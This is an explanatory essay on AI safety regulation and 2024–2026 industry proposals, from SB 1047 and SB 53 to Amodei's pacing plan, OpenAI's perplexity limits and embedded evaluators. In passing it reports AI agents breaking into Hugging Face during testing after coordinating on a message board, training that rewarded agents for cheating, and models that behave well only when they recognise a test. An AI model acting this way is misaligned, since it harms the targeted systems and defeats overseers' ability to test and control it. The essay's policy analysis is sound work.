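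The final text supports Marcus. A court would have considered how good the company's safety plan was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' plans, so a careful developer might have owed nothing even after a catastrophe. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

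### Builders on both sides

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes a statement by about 120 current and former employees, who warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and said companies could feasibly test for them. According to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These companies employ thousands of people, so the statement doesn't show what most of their staff thought. But it is good evidence that the law also had support from insiders who understood the technology.

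Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support it, mainly because the state could penalise a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. Under this proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe caused partly by its plan falling short of best practice.

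Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's proposed changes. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They kept the audits and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom on Anthropic's behalf that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024).

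Amodei also suggested that experts disagreed because rapid progress makes regulation urgent but may soon make any particular rule out of date. Two people who expect equally fast progress can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a bill, depending on which problem worries them more.

### A speculative danger

LeCun thought the fears of SB 1047's supporters were premature and could harm open research, according to VentureBeat. Some AI investors called the bill a response to science fiction. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) replied that if the risks were fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. The professors thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and called the bill the "bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

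Their reply holds for damages after a catastrophe, because a company that expects no catastrophe also expects to pay no damages, but audits, record-keeping and legal advice cost money whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic's July proposal was a better answer to the sceptics, because it would have let a company ignore risks it didn't believe in and pay if it turned out to be wrong.

The supporters' predicted timing has been fairly accurate. In August 2024 Amodei expected AI to be capable enough for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, and the break-ins of 2026 fell within that period. Because they did limited damage, the break-ins support the forecast about capability more than the fear of catastrophe.

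### Regulating models or uses

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in Time that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought an AI provider, like a motor's manufacturer, could not control what people build with its product.

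Newsom (2024) made a similar objection in his veto message. He wrote that the bill did not account for whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley called such safeguards overkill for an AI designed to write poetry.

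Anthropic's July letter contains the best answer to Ng. Courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented the attack. But developers can train an AI model to refuse to help with an attack, so they have a responsibility that the makers of laptops and motors don't have. Lemley's example is also weaker than it looks, since models that cost $100 million to train are usually general-purpose, and the same model may write a poem for one customer and search for software flaws for another.

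Ng still has a point about ordinary misuse such as fraud, which a model often can't detect, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. Rules about uses are much less help with loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them, so a law about applications would hardly have covered it.

SB 1047 would have covered that break-in only in part. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases did not apply to testing, but its duties to write a safety plan and take reasonable care began before training. Developers would also have had to report failures of their controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI staff found the agents' message board in late June, about two weeks before the attack, so the attorney general might have heard about it in time to ask questions. But OpenAI could have argued that a message board did not yet raise that risk.

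Newsom also objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's text supports this objection. The state agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train, and as computing power became cheaper, developers could have trained models as powerful as those of 2024 without reaching the $100 million threshold. Supporters could reply that the most expensive models tend to develop new dangerous abilities first. That is a good reason to start with them, but the law should have let the agency lower the dollar threshold too.

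### Open-source developers

Open-source developers publish their models so that anyone can download and change them. LeCun predicted in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". He then worked at Meta, the best-known company publishing large models this way. Li feared that programmers would stop building on models that someone else could switch off, and that universities would lose access to the models they study.

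Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, pointed out that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only models under a developer's own control. The final text confirms this, so Meta would not have needed a way to disable copies on other people's computers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the $10 million threshold for further training reflected concerns from the open-source community. A student who downloaded a model and adapted it for a few thousand dollars would not have become responsible for it under the bill.

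Bengio admitted that compliance would be harder for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The bill required a developer's safety plan to consider what might happen after other people modified the model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The bill might therefore have stopped a company from publishing a very capable model. Bengio thought a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide when releasing such a model was worth the risk. Li was wrong about the shutdown rule, but she and LeCun had reason to think the bill could make some future models unavailable to researchers.

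### Congress or California

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it thought the federal government, rather than states, should write the rules. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

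Senator Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect Congress to pass one. Bengio and Amodei took much the same view. The bill also gave way to any overriding federal law, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Fortune reports that Wiener responded to the concern about companies leaving California by saying the law would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters.

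Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument too. He wrote that California might well have to act alone, that it could not wait for a major catastrophe, and that there should be enforceable consequences for bad actors. He vetoed the bill because he thought it targeted the wrong models and was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do. Senator Scott Wiener answered in a statement that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary promises are not enforceable.

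People's positions on SB 1047 did not reliably show how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Newsom, OpenAI and Li, who wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance", opposed the bill but accepted that AI needed rules. Some supporters were not especially worried about human extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for arguing that companies exaggerate what language models can do, supported the bill but has said he thinks extinction from AI is unlikely. One of the bill's sponsors, a progressive non-profit, joined because it wanted the public computing cluster for academics that the bill also proposed, according to Astral Codex Ten.

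### What later laws kept

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that he asked Li to help. The group's 2025 report called for more openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Wiener turned these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

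SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. It doesn't prescribe technical standards, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047. The legislature dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases and duty of reasonable care. It kept the whistleblower protections, the plan for a public computing cluster and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law's findings include loss of control among the dangers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

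These changes met several of Li's objections, so her move from opposing SB 1047 to co-leading the report behind SB 53 doesn't show that she had become more worried. The largest change was in enforcement. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model. The law may still help, because the public, investors and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published promises.

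New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as SB 1047 would have. California now allows 15 days in most cases, as Anthropic had proposed. In 2026, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Illinois enacted SB 315, which Senator Scott Wiener's office describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

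### Amodei asks for more than SB 1047

Anthropic supported all three state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that openness was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that outside experts test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

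| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Amodei's proposal (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit of the developer's compliance | None required | Mandatory tests of the most powerful models |
| Dangerous models | Developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban on release | Government can block or reverse a release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Not required | Not specified |
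| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Promptly |

This is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, about which Amodei says he had "mixed feelings". The bill let developers make the first judgement about whether their models were safe, and Anthropic still objected to the state acting before any harm occurred. Amodei says nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have required useless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks newer models have since made the risks clear, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find security flaws.

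He had also left room for this change. In his August 2024 letter, he predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and he proposed them after 22 months. But the letter made such rules conditional on companies having established which precautions work, while the 2026 essay justifies them mainly on the grounds that the danger has become obvious. It is still doubtful that companies have established which precautions work against loss of control. Some models can recognise a test, so a government tester could approve one that behaves well only while it is being tested.

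Amodei's proposal allows for some of this uncertainty. Private testers could evaluate models under government supervision, which might let testing methods change faster than legislation, and officials could block releases only for the four listed risks. He also accepts that stronger measures may become necessary. However, the Hugging Face break-in a month later happened before the agents could have failed a final safety test, so the power to block releases would not have stopped it. Companies would also need rules for containing models during training and testing, which his proposal covers mainly through security standards meant to protect models from outside attackers.

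The legislators who wrote the state laws soon wanted more as well. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that in September 2026 he and his counterparts in New York and Illinois cited the break-in and asked the leading companies to agree to pace their development until safety research caught up, with independent checks on compliance. Amodei had begun to argue for a slower pace too, and in November he added a set of principles for legislation.

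## The 2026 proposals by AI companies to slow down

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company and the AI industry. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. By December, OpenAI had proposed limits on how capable AI should become. Some critics thought the companies were protecting themselves, others thought the proposals were far too weak, and the Trump administration opposed any binding limits.

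### A resignation and an estimate

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

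Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was talking about future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low, which fits his earlier view that most of the hard problems are still to come.

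Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public would take Hubinger's 10% figure for an expert estimate. Gold pointed out that nobody has ever observed AI cause an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk at zero. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence than his percentage, because he is in a position to know whether it has one.

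### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Both reasons are open to dispute, since OpenAI's loss record has other possible explanations and better safeguards might have stopped the agents.

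Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
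- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it could otherwise be illegal.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The steps address Coxon's point about competitors. A company has little reason to slow down alone if it believes its rivals will carry on, because it would lose customers and might not make the world much safer. An agreement changes this only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it, which is why Amodei put the evaluators first.

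He used "pacing" to mean that companies could keep training models but should take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and have outsiders confirm that they had. His request is much harder to check than the biologists' halt of 1974, because people can disagree for years about how much time is enough.

In November Amodei added five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would regulate the overall pace of frontier development. He reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

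### Was it too early to pause in 2023?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

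He is right that experiments on the models of early 2023 could not have shown researchers how hundreds of agents would persuade one another to attack another company. But the signatories of the letter had also asked the laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and had asked governments to build up regulators. None of that required more capable models. If the companies had started this work in 2023, embedded evaluators might not have been new when Anthropic introduced them in the autumn of 2026.

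Amodei's argument also requires tight timing. Developers have to wait until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying, then slow down before models become too dangerous to control. If he is right that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within a year, there is little time to negotiate the agreements that the rest of his plan depends on.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four recommendations. Companies should monitor their models' dangerous capabilities and alignment, give a dedicated team responsibility for the controls, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and set up an independent board committee to oversee this work. Several of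 the companies already did some of this.

President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", meaning that a company can break it without a legal penalty. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so both men could agree to it with different expectations.

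That same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord would help in such a case only if the auditor or the board committee heard about the warnings and could make the executives act on them.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted frontier companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limit as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Before passing each level, they would have to show that their safeguards worked.

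*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's reason for seeking limits, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. This goes further than the usual worry about misaligned goals. Similarly, a patient who cannot follow any of their doctor's reasoning has no way to notice a mistake or to refuse sensibly, even if the doctor wants only the best for them.

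Eight days earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely options. The pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November is the logarithm of perplexity. The table uses the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. The last column is a geometric average.

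| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small changes on this scale correspond to very large changes in what models can do, so a small measurement error could matter a great deal. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI, a developer would also get from 0.76 to the range in the last row in only five or six months.

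One advantage of perplexity is that a company cannot improve it by letting a model reason for longer. Another is that a single number is easier to put into an agreement than a long list of tests. Perplexity may also work better than the limits on computing power that legislators have used, such as California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who makes this point. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on computing power does not account for those gains.

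Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) uses his figures to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same because their losses are almost identical, at about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

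Companies that reached the limit could therefore keep improving their models through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face break-in lends his warning some support, because OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for cheating. He also considers loss easy to game. For example, a company might leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later, so the model would score badly on the official test but still become an excellent programmer.

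The companies' figures are not comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and easier to predict. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on its own secret collection of text. It would have to adjust for companies cutting text into pieces of different lengths, which changes the average loss per piece.

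Perplexity also doesn't match what Altman and Brockman want to limit, which is how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models were already better than people at predicting the next piece of text. Perplexity can be used to compare models with each other but not to locate human ability on the scale, so the companies would have to choose the limits by looking at what earlier models could do and guessing about the next ones.

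Kaplan's objections rule out a limit based on loss alone, but loss could still be one measure among several. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three others: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The computing power measure could reveal that a company had stopped at the loss limit and moved its chips to reinforcement learning.

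### The charge of self-interest

In his essay "No, Anderson Cooper...", Gary Marcus argued that human extinction from AI is implausible and that alarm about it enriches the companies. Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that the calls for a slowdown were "theater". He thinks the companies know they will carry on and want to look responsible while keeping control of how governments regulate them. He also expects that once the companies have shareholders, an executive who misses a target could use the warnings as an excuse and say the company had been busy saving humanity.

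In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, and in Karpf's view Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. On this view, the companies should not set the pace, however sincere their leaders are.

The charge is hard to test because sincere concern and the pursuit of profit often lead to the same decisions. Amodei believes that a careful company can get its rivals to behave better, especially if it is in the lead. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He also concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He would want Anthropic to be ahead whether he was sincere or cared only about profit, and his motives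 would change his decisions only where safety hurt the business.

| | A company seeking advantage would | A sincere company would | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Propose rules that mostly burden its rivals | Accept some costs before its rivals do | Anthropic admitted evaluators without waiting for a law. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September |
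| Checking | Choose its own inspectors and keep the power to dismiss them | Accept inspectors it cannot dismiss | Anthropic's evaluators are there voluntarily, though Amodei wants the law to require them everywhere |
| Measurement | Prefer a measure that only it can check | Let outsiders repeat the measurement | OpenAI and Anthropic have published their losses, each on its own private code |
| Timing | Set limits that it does not expect to reach soon | Accept a limit that could delay its next model | The companies have not agreed on any limit |

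The evidence that the companies are sincere is mixed. Publishing the losses had a downside for them, since it told competitors where each company stood. The September pause may have hurt OpenAI more, but the evidence for that is OpenAI's own statement that it came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also put off selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". That looks like a sacrifice, though Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his plan easier for companies to accept, so their acceptance would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

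Marcus's claim that alarm enriches the companies is only partly convincing. Frightening stories may persuade investors that a product is powerful. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies fill prospectuses with warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Alarm also gives legislators a reason to restrict the companies and gives customers a reason to hesitate.

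The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture story, in which a company encourages regulation to keep out competitors. Tabarrok has long criticised American drug regulators for being too cautious, so he is unlikely to excuse regulation. The story fits these proposals badly in one respect. Regulation usually protects established firms when small firms find it harder to comply, but limits on frontier models would fall mainly on the few companies that can afford to build them. Jordan himself thinks freely downloadable Chinese models could take much of the market from OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would give those models time to catch up.

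Critics can still make a subtler charge of self-interest. A company might welcome a limit because it is in the lead and the limit would stop others from overtaking it, or because it has fallen behind and the limit would make the leader wait. People can therefore explain almost any proposal by self-interest. Kaplan's objections to perplexity could be self-interested too, but his comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is still correct.

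The clearest conflict of interest concerns competition law. Rivals who agree to hold back their products usually break it, because customers end up with less choice and higher prices. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The companies do have a real problem, because a court might treat an agreement to delay a dangerous model as a cartel. A government could solve it with a narrow exemption that covered only published safety limits, required officials to be present at the companies' discussions, and kept competition law in force for agreements about prices and customers. A company that wanted only to slow down safely would have little reason to refuse those terms, so its response would be a fairly good test of its motives.

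### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that a bank lets supervisors in because the government requires it, and listens to them because the government can punish it. He thinks evaluators without this backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

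He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has also questioned whether such evaluators would be independent.

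The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that evaluators' pay is only part of the problem. The unpaid investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which counts against Karpf's bleakest predictions. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, and even unpaid evaluators can miss the most important facts if they aren't allowed to look everywhere.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Several groups are harder to influence than one, and a group that was too friendly to the company would risk being contradicted by another. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's permission. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

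On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

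Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, especially when they include ways to break into computers, and dismissed employees have reasons to describe their own conduct favorably. Either way, the dispute does harm, because an evaluator depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. The three researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement, and if staff are unsure what they may say to METR, they will probably say less. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator.

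A company and its evaluators would both benefit from agreeing in advance on what employees may tell the evaluators and how to protect secrets. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes. The public would then have some way to tell whether a claimed leak was real or an excuse.

### Too weak?

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for a moratorium on new data centres, thought Amodei's proposal did not go far enough. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the technology columnist Olson (2026) argues that if Amodei really agrees with Coxon, as he said in television interviews, he should stop Anthropic's work on AI that builds its own successors. She found Amodei vague about everything except the evaluators. She cites the biologists' moratorium of 1974 as evidence that scientists can stop work they consider too dangerous.

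Her argument points to a tension in Amodei's position. He thinks AI that improves itself could outrun people's ability to control it, and that developers should pursue it very carefully "if at all", yet Anthropic is pursuing it. His answer is that authoritarian countries would carry on if Anthropic stopped. That is a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why he wouldn't ask every company to stop this kind of research together. His November proposal for speed limits is somewhat closer to Olson's position.

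A ban on self-improvement would be hard to define, though. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company has no separate self-improvement laboratory that it could close. Legislators would have to decide how much of the research AI may do, or how closely people must supervise it. Anthropic's figures on AI's share of its research could help them set those limits.

Olson also thinks that stopping would cost less than investors fear, because most businesses have yet to make good use of the AI they can already buy, and many prefer smaller, cheaper models. She mentions that OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July. The cut suggests that customers want cheap models, but also that companies cannot charge much for them. A company that gave up frontier research might end up selling a product that many others could copy.

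### The Trump administration and China

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

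These statements combine the objection that the danger is imaginary with the objection that it is real but companies should deal with it themselves. Sacks has made both. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy to capture regulators, and in September 2026 he praised the companies for taking responsibility. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the praise seems to imply that the danger is real. The administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously.

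Competition with China is the stronger objection. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump on this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares part of the concern, since he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. But if American companies took an extra two years while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the United States would lose its lead unless that lead was longer than two years. Democracies might be able to manage a short delay alone, but an agreement with China looks close to essential for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

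Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and supplies. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This is a good reply to people who want to win the race whatever the risk, because a country gains nothing by being the first to lose control of a system. But it does not resolve the problem for a government that expects to keep control of its own AI and fears what a rival would do with a better one.

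### Where opponents agree

People who disagree sharply about the risk of extinction often agree that outsiders should inspect AI companies. Marcus finds extinction implausible but supported SB 1047, which included annual audits. Hubinger works for a company that has invited evaluators in. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, signed a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors supporting independent audits. Even the White House accord recommends outside auditors.

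They can agree on inspection because it is useful whatever the inspectors find. If Jordan is right that the calls to slow down are for show, evaluators could report that a company had kept training after announcing a pause. They could also warn the public before a dangerous system left the company, if Amodei is right about the danger. Inspection would give Karpf, who doubts the companies' promises, and Olson, who doubts that anyone can control what the companies are building, better evidence than an essay by a chief executive.

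The agreement does not extend to how much power the inspectors should have. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and face no penalty for ignoring them. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and in June he proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Karpf, citing former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, wants regulators to enforce the law more aggressively and does not want the industry to design the rules at all. Public funding and a legal right of access would address most of his objections to the evaluators, but only a government can provide either, and the American government opposes robust regulation.
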